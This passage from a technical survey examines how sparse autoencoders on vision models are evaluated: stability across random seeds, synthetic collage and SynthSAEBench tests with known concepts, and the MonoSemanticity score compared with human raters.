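Starting with the best single match, 0.90, leaves $d_2$ with a poor partner and gives an average of at most 0.57. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. It replaces each cosine with 1 minus the cosine, so the best pairing has the smallest total. It then subtracts the smallest entry in each row from that row and does the same for the columns. Each subtraction changes the total of every complete pairing equally, so the best pairing stays the best. Here the resulting zeros already contain a complete pairing: $d_1$ with $d'_2$, $d_2$ with $d'_1$ and $d_3$ with $d'_3$. The stability is (0.80 + 0.85 + 0.60)/3 = 0.75. Larger tables usually need further rounds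 of adjustment.

*Aligned Training* (2026) uses a simpler measure, which matches each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. It gives 0.78 here, because it allows both $d_1$ and $d_2$ to match $d'_1$.

Fel and colleagues measured stability across four runs that differed only in the random seed. Their comparison on DINOv2 includes two older methods, semi-NMF and convex NMF, which factorise the matrix of activations. Convex NMF, like the archetypal SAE, builds its atoms from averages of the data.

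| Method | Variance explained | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| Vanilla (ReLU) SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.999 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.973 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.999 |

Stability and coherence rise almost together. The dictionaries that agree best between runs are the ones furthest from the classical condition for unique codes.

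### What an average of 0.54 conceals

A stability near 0.5 is an average that several different patterns could produce. Fel and colleagues take it, as a first approximation, to mean that half the concepts survive a new seed and the other half are new. Unrelated atoms in 768 dimensions would pair with a cosine of roughly 0.1, so the score would be about 0.55 if half the atoms recurred exactly. It would be nearly the same if 30% of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.37, or if every atom had turned by 57 degrees and none had recurred. Fel and colleagues give an intermediate example, in which the second most important "rabbit" feature of one run has a cosine of only 0.58 with its counterpart in another.

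Settling the matter requires the distribution of the cosines. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, reports the share of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 alongside the mean. Paulo and Belrose (2025) give the fullest account, for language models, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They count a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by atoms both pair it with the same feature in the other run, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The distribution of cosines had two peaks, which makes a cut-off reasonable. In SAEs with about 32,000 features on the small model Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, they shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

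Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found a sharper drop as more features were active, with about 64% of features stable at 64 active at a time, 56% at 128, and almost none at 256. If the same holds for vision, the roughly 200 active features in the DINOv2 comparison may partly explain TopK's low score. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK SAEs, as was the case on DINOv2.

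A feature that fails to recur may still be a good one. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write explanations of features, then tested how well the explanations predicted where the features fire. One feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with the feature paired with it in the other run was 0.10. If a model has more concepts than the dictionary can hold, two runs can each find a different selection. Conversely, an explanation can sound right for a feature that only reflects the seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared on the random copy, so stability did reflect something the model had learned in training.

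### Agreement that the method builds in

Archetypal SAEs may be so stable because of how they are initialised. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that both runs start from the same K-Means centroids, so their initial dictionaries are identical. This fits the published pseudocode, where every atom starts as a single centroid. If the runs share their centroids, the seed can affect only the encoder. Two TopK SAEs, by contrast, start from random atoms and have to reach agreement through training. The stability score of 0.927 therefore shows that two archetypal runs stay close together, which is a weaker claim than that they find the same dictionary from different starts. Rerunning K-Means for every seed would test the stronger claim, as would giving two TopK SAEs the same initial decoder. Paulo and Belrose raise the same suspicion about a study that matched features across neighbouring layers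 of Gemma 2, because every SAE in that collection had the same random seed.

The theory from Fel and colleagues doesn't guarantee that two training runs will give similar archetypal dictionaries. For identical data, their bound on the distance between two such dictionaries is $2\sqrt{m}$ times the norm of the whole data matrix. No atom in the convex hull of the data can be longer than that norm, so any two dictionaries in the hull satisfy the bound, however different they are.

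RA-SAE's atoms also resemble one another more than TopK's do. The stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report (5.9 for RA-SAE and 141.6 for TopK) imply that the average squared cosine between an atom and the dictionary's dominant direction is 0.17 for RA-SAE and 0.007 for TopK. Two unrelated dictionaries whose atoms all lean toward the same direction would match better than dictionaries of random atoms in 768 dimensions. The published comparison has no baseline for this effect.

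A dictionary can be wrong even if training from independent starts always produces it. In the example of red and round patches, a penalty on active features leads to the atoms (2, 1) and (1, 2) every time training succeeds, so stability is 1 but both concepts are wrong. Comparing that dictionary with the correct one gives a stability of 0.89, which would look like near-perfect agreement. Absorption can also recur across runs, because the training objective favors replacing "bird" with "birds other than ducks" each time. Convex NMF has the highest stability on DINOv2, but it explains little more than half the variance and does badly at recovering the known objects in synthetic collages.

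### Each type of SAE presupposes a shape of concept

Some shared errors come from the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) analyses the region of activation space in which a feature fires. A feature can be monosemantic only if this region matches the one its concept occupies, so each encoder suits concepts of a certain shape.

| SAE | Where a feature fires | Concepts that fit |
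|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Groups that a single flat cut separates from the rest |
| TopK | In a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin | Groups that differ in direction and all need the same number of features |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Groups separated by distance |

SpaDE is Hindupur and colleagues' own design. It computes the squared distance from the activation to each learned point, then converts the distances into strengths that sum to 1, most of which are zero.

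They tested the analysis on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the origin and others further out, so no straight line could separate an inner cluster from the rest. ReLU and JumpReLU features reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE reached 1 on both. A second test used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, because it uses the same number of features for every input.

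Two runs can also differ when a concept's patches vary in every direction within a plane, because many pairs of atoms can span that plane. Rotating a perpendicular pair by 45 degrees within the plane lowers the cosine similarity between matched atoms to 0.71. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a related distinction between methods that treat a concept as a direction and those that treat it as a point. Doubling an activation's length gives more of the same concept if concepts are directions, but may give a different concept if they are points.

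Hindupur and colleagues trained SAEs with 200 features on DINOv2 activations from ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best features had the highest F1 scores, including a perfect 1 for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. The classes form clusters in DINOv2's activations, which is the structure SpaDE assumes. The experiments cover only mutually exclusive concepts, not ones that can occur in the same patch, such as red and round.

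## Synthetic tests in which the true concepts are known

Two dictionaries that agree can both be wrong. Testing on photographs can't reveal this, because nobody knows which concepts the vision model found in them. Researchers can instead generate images, or even the activations, from a known list of concepts and check whether the SAE recovers the list.

### Collages of known objects

Fel and colleagues built their soft identifiability benchmark from synthetic images in which the true concepts are known. They used the image generator Midjourney to make pictures for twelve themed sets, such as gems, flowers and potions, with 9 to 20 objects in each set. For each set, a program then made 4,000 collages of four distinct objects, 2,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. A vision model turned each collage into a single pooled activation vector, and the researchers trained the SAE on these vectors.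 They gave its dictionary as many atoms as the set had objects, so that each object could have its own atom.

Let $y_j$ be 1 if object $j$ is in a collage and 0 if it isn't, and let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$. The score for object $j$ is

$$\text{Accuracy}_j = \max_{\lambda,\, i}\ P\big[(z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big],$$

which is the share of collages that the best feature classifies correctly with the best threshold $\lambda$. The candidate thresholds are the 1st to 100th percentiles of the strengths. The final score is the average over all the objects in a set, and then over the twelve sets.

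Here is the calculation for one object, a ruby, with ten collages and two of the features:

| Collage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby present | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Feature A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, feature A detects two of the four rubies and gives no false positives, so it classifies 8 of the 10 collages correctly. No other threshold for feature A does better. With a threshold of 0.4, feature B detects all four rubies and gives one false positive, so it classifies 9 correctly. If none of the other features does better, the accuracy for rubies is 0.9, even though feature B fires most strongly on a collage without a ruby.

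The formula also lets one feature be the best match for several objects. Suppose a set has 20 gems and a feature fires whenever a ruby or an emerald is present. As a ruby detector, it errs only on collages with an emerald and no ruby, which make up $\tfrac{4}{20} \times \tfrac{16}{19} \approx 17\%$ of the total. It therefore scores 0.83 for both rubies and emeralds, although it doesn't distinguish between them.

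### The score of a feature that never fires

The 100th percentile is the highest strength a feature reaches, so with that threshold the feature never counts as active. Such a silent detector is right whenever the object is absent. In the ruby example it scores 0.6. With $m$ objects in a set and four in each collage, its average accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{4}{m},$$

which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. If the set sizes were spread evenly from 9 to 20, the average would be 0.71. Every method has this option for every object, so these values are a floor that no method can fall below. The floor holds even if some objects appear more often than others, because every collage contains exactly four of the $m$ objects.

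The formula depends on the four objects being distinct. If the program could draw the same object twice, the floor would be $(1 - 1/m)^4$, which is at least 0.62. One of the published scores for the flower set is 0.610, below that floor, so the scores agree with the description of the benchmark.

The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the number of objects in each set, which Fel and colleagues report only as a range. For example, a set whose lowest published score is 0.764 can't have 17 objects, because the floor would then be 0.765. The table below lists each set's lowest score across all methods and four vision models, then the largest number of objects consistent with that score. The last two columns give the accuracy of two SAEs on DINOv2.

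| Set | Lowest score | Most objects possible | Highest possible floor | TopK | A-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.765 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.791 | 0.943 |
| Birds | 0.765 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.794 | 0.941 |
| Books | 0.768 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.810 | 0.969 |
| Candy | 0.767 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.828 | 0.972 |
| Cards | 0.766 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.824 | 0.975 |
| Cocktails | 0.809 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.841 | 0.890 |
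| Flowers | 0.610 | 10 | 0.600 | 0.773 | 0.959 |
| Gems | 0.811 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.959 |
| Landscapes | 0.694 | 13 | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.968 |
| Planets | 0.769 | 17 | 0.765 | 0.818 | 0.928 |
| Potions | 0.810 | 20 | 0.800 | 0.839 | 0.913 |
| Watches | 0.764 | 16 | 0.750 | 0.819 | 0.961 |

The average floor is therefore at most 0.753. It is probably closer to this limit than to 0.71, because the lowest scores bunch together, which would be odd if the sets had twelve different sizes. For example, K-Means scores between 0.809 and 0.812 on cocktails with all four vision models, as expected if most of the score came from collages without the object.

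### The results against the floor

The silent detector is wrong on 25% to 29% of the decisions, depending on the floor. A fairer way to read the results is to ask what share of those errors each method removes. These are the figures for DINOv2:

| Method | Accuracy | Errors removed, floor 0.71 | Errors removed, floor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.765 | 20% | 5% |
| K-Means | 0.768 | 21% | 6% |
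| PCA | 0.798 | 31% | 18% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.801 | 32% | 20% |
| Vanilla (ReLU) SAE | 0.805 | 33% | 21% |
| ICA | 0.809 | 35% | 23% |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 36% | 25% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 42% | 31% |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 81% | 78% |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 82% | 79% |

A TopK SAE with an accuracy of 0.81 removes only a quarter to a third of the errors, while the archetypal SAEs remove about four fifths, so their lead looks larger once the floor is subtracted. The lead is also consistent. Across all sets and vision models, the lowest archetypal score (0.8901) is just above the highest score of any other method (0.8900).

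Comparisons between sets change more. TopK has its lowest accuracy on flowers and its highest on gems. But it makes at least 43% fewer errors than the silent detector on flowers, compared with 25% fewer on gems if that set has 20 objects. Accuracy is higher on gems mainly because each gem is absent more often.

Three older methods, K-Means, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA), are at a disadvantage that has little to do with the concepts they find. K-Means assigns each collage to one cluster, so it can report only one of the four objects in an image. Even if each object had its own cluster, containing only collages with that object, it would be missed in three quarters of the collages that contain it, and the accuracy would be $1 - 3/m$. PCA and ICA find directions whose sign is arbitrary. A component that falls when a ruby appears is as informative as one that rises, but the rule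 $z_i > \lambda$ can use only the one that rises, and the published formula does not correct for this.

### Why archetypal atoms fit collages

The way the benchmark makes its images may favour atoms built from averages. Suppose, as a simplification, that the pooled activation of a collage is the average of four object vectors, and let $o_r$ be the ruby's vector and $\bar o$ the average over all objects. If every object is equally likely to appear, the average activation of the collages with a ruby, minus the average of all collages, is

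$$\bar x_r - \bar x = \frac{m-4}{4(m-1)}\,(o_r - \bar o).$$

When activations are averaged over the collages that contain a ruby, the other three gems average out, and what remains points in the direction that distinguishes a ruby from the average gem. An activation with the mean subtracted is a sum of four such directions, one for each gem present. So once the activations have been standardised, the ideal dictionary lies within the convex hull of the data, where an archetypal SAE searches.

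This can't be the whole explanation, because convex NMF also uses averages of the data and has the lowest accuracy in the table. An ordinary TopK SAE could learn the same ideal atoms, so its low score suggests that training failed to find them, perhaps because 2,000 collages are too few. The archetypal SAE's initial atoms may also matter. Training a TopK SAE from the same initial atoms would help separate these causes.

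The simple averaging argument also fails when concepts occur together. In the earlier example, every duck patch contains a bird direction $b$ and a duck direction $k$. If birds appear in 10% of patches, the average duck patch minus the overall average contains $0.9b$ as well as a multiple of $k$, so it mixes the two concepts. An archetypal SAE could still reach $k$ by choosing different weights, but not by taking the plain average.

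### What collages leave out

Collages are easier than photographs in this respect because their objects are almost unrelated. A ruby leaves only three places for other gems, which makes each of them slightly less likely to appear, but nothing else connects them. No object is a kind of another, so a specific feature cannot absorb a more general one. The objects also appear without their usual surroundings and do not hide one another, whereas a photograph of a fishing reel usually includes hands and water.

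Setting the dictionary size to the number of objects removes another difficulty. With 16 atoms for 16 gems, an SAE that uses two atoms for one gem has too few left for the others. In a real vision model the number of concepts is unknown, and a large dictionary leaves room for splitting and combined features. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) also trains SAEs on 2,000 random collages, but repeats one experiment with 100, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 concepts, ten times each.

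Pooling discards location, so a feature could respond to the background around a ruby and still detect rubies perfectly. Testing location would require a generator that assigns concepts to known patches. Separately, Klotz and colleagues point out that complex images lack ground truth, which edited photographs may help provide.

The formula selects the feature and threshold on the same images that it scores, which raises every method's score. Up to 20 features with 100 thresholds each give 2,000 candidates for one object. But an accuracy near 0.8 measured on 2,000 images has a standard error of about 0.009, so picking a lucky candidate might add about 0.02, which is too little to explain A-SAE's lead of 0.13 over TopK. The lack of a linear probe on the pooled activations is a more serious problem, because a probe would help to separate the SAE's errors from those of a vision model that confuses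 two similar potions.

### Making the activations directly

Leaving out the vision model removes its errors. The experimenter invents a dictionary of true directions, adds a few of them together to make each activation, and trains an SAE on these activations. Any failure must then come from the SAE or its training.

Synthetic tests with known concepts predate the collages. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) follows a 2022 design by Sharkey and colleagues, with more concepts than dimensions, and divides the concepts into equal groups so that their activity is correlated. In a later synthetic test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Such results are hard to compare because nearly every study builds its own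 data generator.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a shared synthetic benchmark. Its standard version has 16,384 true concepts in 768 dimensions. Each concept starts with a random direction, which an optimisation step then makes as close to perpendicular to the others as it can. The absolute cosine between a concept's direction and its closest neighbour's still averages about 0.15. A few concepts are common and most are rare, with initial firing probabilities from 0.4 down to 0.0005, and each activation contains 34 concepts on average.

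To make concepts occur together, the generator draws one random number $g_i$ for each concept from a bell curve and activates the concept if the number exceeds a threshold. A concept with a probability of 10% gets the threshold 1.28, which a standard bell curve exceeds 10% of the time. The numbers for different concepts are not independent:

$$g_i = \sum_{k=1}^{25} F_{ik}\,\epsilon_k + \sqrt{\delta_i}\;\eta_i .$$

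Here the 25 numbers $\epsilon_k$ are shared by all concepts, $\eta_i$ belongs to concept $i$ alone, and $\delta_i$ keeps the total variance at 1. Two concepts with similar weights $F$ tend to exceed their thresholds together. At the standard settings the effect is small. A typical pair has a correlation of about 0.05, positive or negative. With a positive correlation of that size, two concepts that each fire 10% of the time might fire together in 1.15% of activations instead of 1%.

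The hierarchy links concepts much more strongly. The generator arranges 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of "golden retriever" under "dog" under "animal". A child can fire only if its parent does, and if several children of one parent would fire, the generator keeps one at random. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. These rules would make the lower concepts too rare, so the generator raises their initial probabilities. If a child should fire in 2% of activations and its parent fires in 10%, the generator starts from 20% and adds a correction for competition between siblings.

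The last step is to multiply each active concept's direction by a random strength and add the results to a constant vector. The activation is therefore a sparse weighted sum of directions, as the linear representation hypothesis requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement because an SAE that fails when the hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to succeed on a real network.

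### Scoring atoms and firings separately

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. Despite its name, it is an average of cosines. It uses the same optimal pairing as the stability score, except that the true directions $t_i$ replace the second dictionary:

$$\text{MCC} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \lvert d_j \cdot t_{\pi(j)} \rvert .$$

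MCC pairs each of the $m$ atoms with a different true direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features, so three quarters of the true concepts remain unpaired and don't affect the score. Random atoms would score roughly 0.15, the cosine between a random direction and the nearest true one. In a space with few dimensions, a high MCC can be as misleading as high stability was for the red and round patches.

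An atom can point in the right direction while its feature fires on the wrong activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore also compute a support F1, which compares the set of activations on which a feature fires with the set on which its true concept is present. They match each SAE feature to the true direction closest to its atom and average F1 over the features. A feature counts as firing at any strength above zero.

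Absorption lowers both measures. Suppose "dog" is present in 100 activations, 20 of which also contain "poodle", and the two true directions are perpendicular. An SAE learns a dog feature that has the correct atom but doesn't fire on poodles. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.8, so its F1 is 0.89. The poodle feature has to reconstruct both concepts, so its atom lies halfway between their directions, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The MCC for the pair is (1 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.85.

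The F1 of the poodle feature depends on which true concept it is matched to, and that choice is almost arbitrary. The feature fires on every poodle and on nothing else, so it scores 1 if its atom is very slightly closer to "poodle", but if the atom is slightly closer to "dog", its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. Several features can also be matched to the same true concept, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a separate uniqueness score, which is the number of different true concepts matched divided by the number of features.

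*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* similarly separates the dictionary from its codes when comparing runs with different seeds. It also uses an oracle solver to recompute the codes for each learned dictionary, which helps show whether disagreement comes from the atoms or the encoder.

### Which SAEs recover the true concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE on 200 million synthetic activations each, with five random seeds and an average of 15 to 45 active features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed almost equally and ranked in the middle.

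Matching Pursuit SAEs, by contrast, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1. They pick active features one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. To find out why they scored poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the true directions closer together, and most SAEs then explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between concepts to improve the reconstruction.

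The best SAE type detected concepts with an F1 of about 0.88, whereas linear probes on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common concepts, so the information was available in linear form. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, which had a separately tuned threshold for each concept, while the SAEs had to represent 16,384 concepts with a quarter as many features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this shortage encourages features to mix concepts, but they consider it realistic because they expect a language model to contain more concepts than any SAE has features.

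Allowing more features to be active raised recall and lowered precision, so differences in F1 depend partly on the number the experimenter chooses. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of the concepts more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every SAE. Strong firings made the directions easier to learn, but weak ones became hard to distinguish from overlap with other concepts.

Known concepts can also be used to test other benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on the same generator and compared their MCC and F1 with scores from three tests designed for language models. SAEs with higher MCC tended to score better with the probe on the $k$ most relevant SAE features. The rank correlations were 0.49 to 0.76 for single concepts that the dictionary was large enough to include. But with 16 features, the probe was more than 99% accurate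 for almost every SAE, and their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another test switches off features to remove a bias from a classifier. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect dictionary, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin could not check tests that rely on written descriptions of features, because random directions have no meaning to describe.

### From synthetic activations to images

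These results do not show how the same SAEs would rank on a vision model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the length of their activations to a layer of the language model Pythia-160m, and judged the amount of overlap against another language model, Gemma 2. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of concepts or the right strength of the correlations for a real network. Neighbouring patches in an image also often show the same object, but SynthSAEBench draws each activation separately, so it cannot test where a feature fires.

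Another assumption is that each concept is a single direction that gets stronger or weaker, which suits ordinary SAEs. Hindupur and colleagues showed that SAEs can miss concepts whose geometry their encoders don't account for, so a different SAE could score best if the generator changed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses a generator in which the true concepts are shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, each occupying several dimensions. An object's orientation might be such a concept, since a full turn brings it back to where it started. A TopK SAE captured these shapes best at an intermediate level of sparsity. Matching each atom to one true direction would make little sense in this test, because a shape such as a circle has no single direction to match.

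The hierarchy may help Matryoshka SAEs in a similar way, since their training favours general concepts in the early features. They kept their lead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, but deeper trees are still hierarchical and may favour them for the same reason. Archetypal SAEs were not among the five types, and Matryoshka SAEs were not in the collage benchmark, so neither test compared the two winners. Training both on collages in which some objects always appear with others would compare them directly.

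## Scores that need no concept labels, and how they compare with human raters

Photographs don't come with a list of true concepts, so people usually judge a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and deciding whether they show one thing. People can't do this for tens of thousands of features, so researchers have automated the judgement in two ways. Some measure how similar a feature's images are. Others have a language model describe the feature, then test whether the description predicts where the feature activates.

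### The similarity of a feature's images

The best-known score of the first kind comes from Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) relies on a second vision model, the reference encoder, which turns every image into one vector. Let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of the vectors for images $n$ and $m$, and let $a_n$ be the feature's strength on image $n$, rescaled so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The score is an average of the similarities over all pairs of images, in which each pair counts according to how strongly both images activate the feature:

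$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}.$$

For example, a feature might have rescaled strengths of 1 and 0.8 on two images of hens, 0.5 on an image of wire netting and 0 on an image of a teapot.

| Pair | Weight $a_n a_m$ | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hen, second hen | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| First hen, netting | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Second hen, netting | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
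| Any pair with the teapot | 0 | any | 0 |

The score is 0.94/1.70 ≈ 0.55. If the feature stopped firing on the netting, only the pair of hens would count and the score would be 0.9. Because the weights decrease gradually, nobody has to decide how many top images to include, and weak responses also affect the score.

The formula does not account for the hens that the feature misses. A feature that fires on one hen in twenty scores as well as one that fires on all of them, so absorption does not lower the score, and splitting a broad concept into narrow ones raises it.

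### What the raters saw and answered

In the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Pach and colleagues compared the score with the judgments of people recruited on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each question showed two grids of 16 images, the ones that most strongly activated two different features or neurons, and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" According to the appendix, 71 annotators judged 1,000 pairs. Three annotators answered each question, and the majority decided. They earned two cents an answer, and half of them gave 24 answers or fewer. The features and neurons came from the last layers of CLIP and SigLIP, with and without SAEs.

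With DINOv2 as the reference encoder, agreement with the majority depended on how far apart the two scores were:

| Difference in MS | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 126 | 56% |
| 0.1–0.2 | 134 | 66% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% |
| 0.3–0.4 | 125 | 81% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 114 | 93% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 84 | 96% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% |

The published overall figure, 82.8%, is based on the assumption that all score differences from 0 to 0.9 are equally common, but within a single SAE small differences are more common. In the SAEs that supplied the CLIP features, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19. If they followed a bell curve, two features picked at random would differ by less than 0.2 more than half the time, and the rates in the table would average about two thirds, compared with one half for guessing. This is only a rough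 estimate because the true distribution is skewed, but it suggests that the score is much better at distinguishing very coherent features from very incoherent ones than at ranking the features of a single SAE.

The raters also saw only the top 16 images, whereas the score takes weaker responses into account too. Their question combined two criteria, whether the images look similar and whether they are focused on the same thing, and images can meet one without the other. A feature for the colour red might fire on roses, fire engines and lipstick, which share a focus but don't look very similar. The raters did not have to name the common concept.

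### Width, sparsity and Matryoshka SAEs

Pach and colleagues used the score to compare SAEs of different sizes. The table gives the results for the last layer of CLIP, again with DINOv2 as the reference encoder. A width of ×4 means that the SAE has four times as many features as the activation vector has numbers.

| | No SAE | ×1 | ×2 | ×4 | ×8 | ×16 | ×64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BatchTopK** | | | | | | | |
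| Average | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Best feature | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Worst feature | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| **Matryoshka** | | | | | | | |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Best feature | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Worst feature | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.12 |

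The main claim that wider SAEs are more monosemantic is based on the score of the best feature, which is chosen from more candidates as the SAE gets wider. The average score rises only up to a width of about ×4 and then falls, though a wide dictionary still contains a larger number of high-scoring features.

Rare features may explain part of the pattern at the extremes. If a feature fires on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, which is close to 1 if the images are near-duplicates and below zero if they are unlike. Very wide dictionaries probably contain many such features, and the best and worst scores in the table do move further apart as dictionaries get wider. Requiring a minimum number of active images would remove this effect, but the formula does not include this requirement.

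Sparsity had a clearer effect. Allowing fewer active features generally raised the scores but worsened reconstruction. The SAEs explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature and 74.9% with 50. Pach and colleagues chose 20. The Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than the BatchTopK SAEs at most widths but explained two or three percentage points less of the variance.

Another experiment shows that the score is higher for specific concepts than for general ones. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species, and gave its five nested groups the same sizes as the top five levels of the taxonomy, from kingdoms to families. The average score rose from 0.06 for the first group, which has to carry the most general information, to 0.24 for the last. A feature for "bird" covers penguins and hummingbirds, so it can't score as high as a feature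 for one family of birds, even though it is no less monosemantic in the ordinary sense of the word.

A high score also doesn't show how a feature will affect the larger model's output. Pach and colleagues increased single features inside LLaVA, a chatbot that receives its images through CLIP. Increasing a feature for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention dogs of any kind, and increasing some other features had no clear effect.

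### Why the original neurons score 0.01

CLIP's own neurons all score close to 0.0135, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004. The formula probably causes this uniformity, since every neuron in five layers is unlikely to be polysemantic to exactly the same degree. A neuron has some value on every image, and after rescaling, most images land in the middle of the range and carry weight. The score therefore comes out near the average similarity of two random images.

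A neuron could have a rescaled activation of 1 on 50 photographs of hens, 0 on a single image and 0.5 on the other 49,949. Its score would be only about 0.01, because pairs of hen photographs carry less than a hundred-thousandth of the total weight, even though a person who saw its top 16 images would call it a hen detector. SAE features avoid this problem because they are zero on most images. Part of the gap in scores between SAEs and neurons therefore comes from these zeros, which TopK SAEs produce by construction, even before training.

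When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller CLIP model as the reference encoder, the same neurons scored about 0.48, which supports this reading.

### The reference encoder sets the scale

An MS of 0.6 means little unless the reference encoder is known. In some encoders the vectors lean in a common direction (anisotropy), so even two unrelated images have a high cosine similarity. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) measured this on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. The mean cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text) and 0.07 in DINOv3. They then scored TopK SAEs trained on all three models, using each model in turn as the reference. Scores were consistently highest with CLIP as the reference, followed by BLIP2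 and then DINOv3.

Much of the difference is a matter of where zero lies, and simple arithmetic removes it. If $\bar s$ is the mean similarity of two random images, one can rescale the score to

$$\frac{\text{MS} - \bar s}{1 - \bar s},$$

so that 0 stands for random images and 1 for identical ones. The ×4 Matryoshka SAE in the table above averages 0.23 with DINOv2 as the reference and 0.62 with CLIP. If the scores of the original neurons stand in for $\bar s$, the rescaled values are 0.22 and 0.27.

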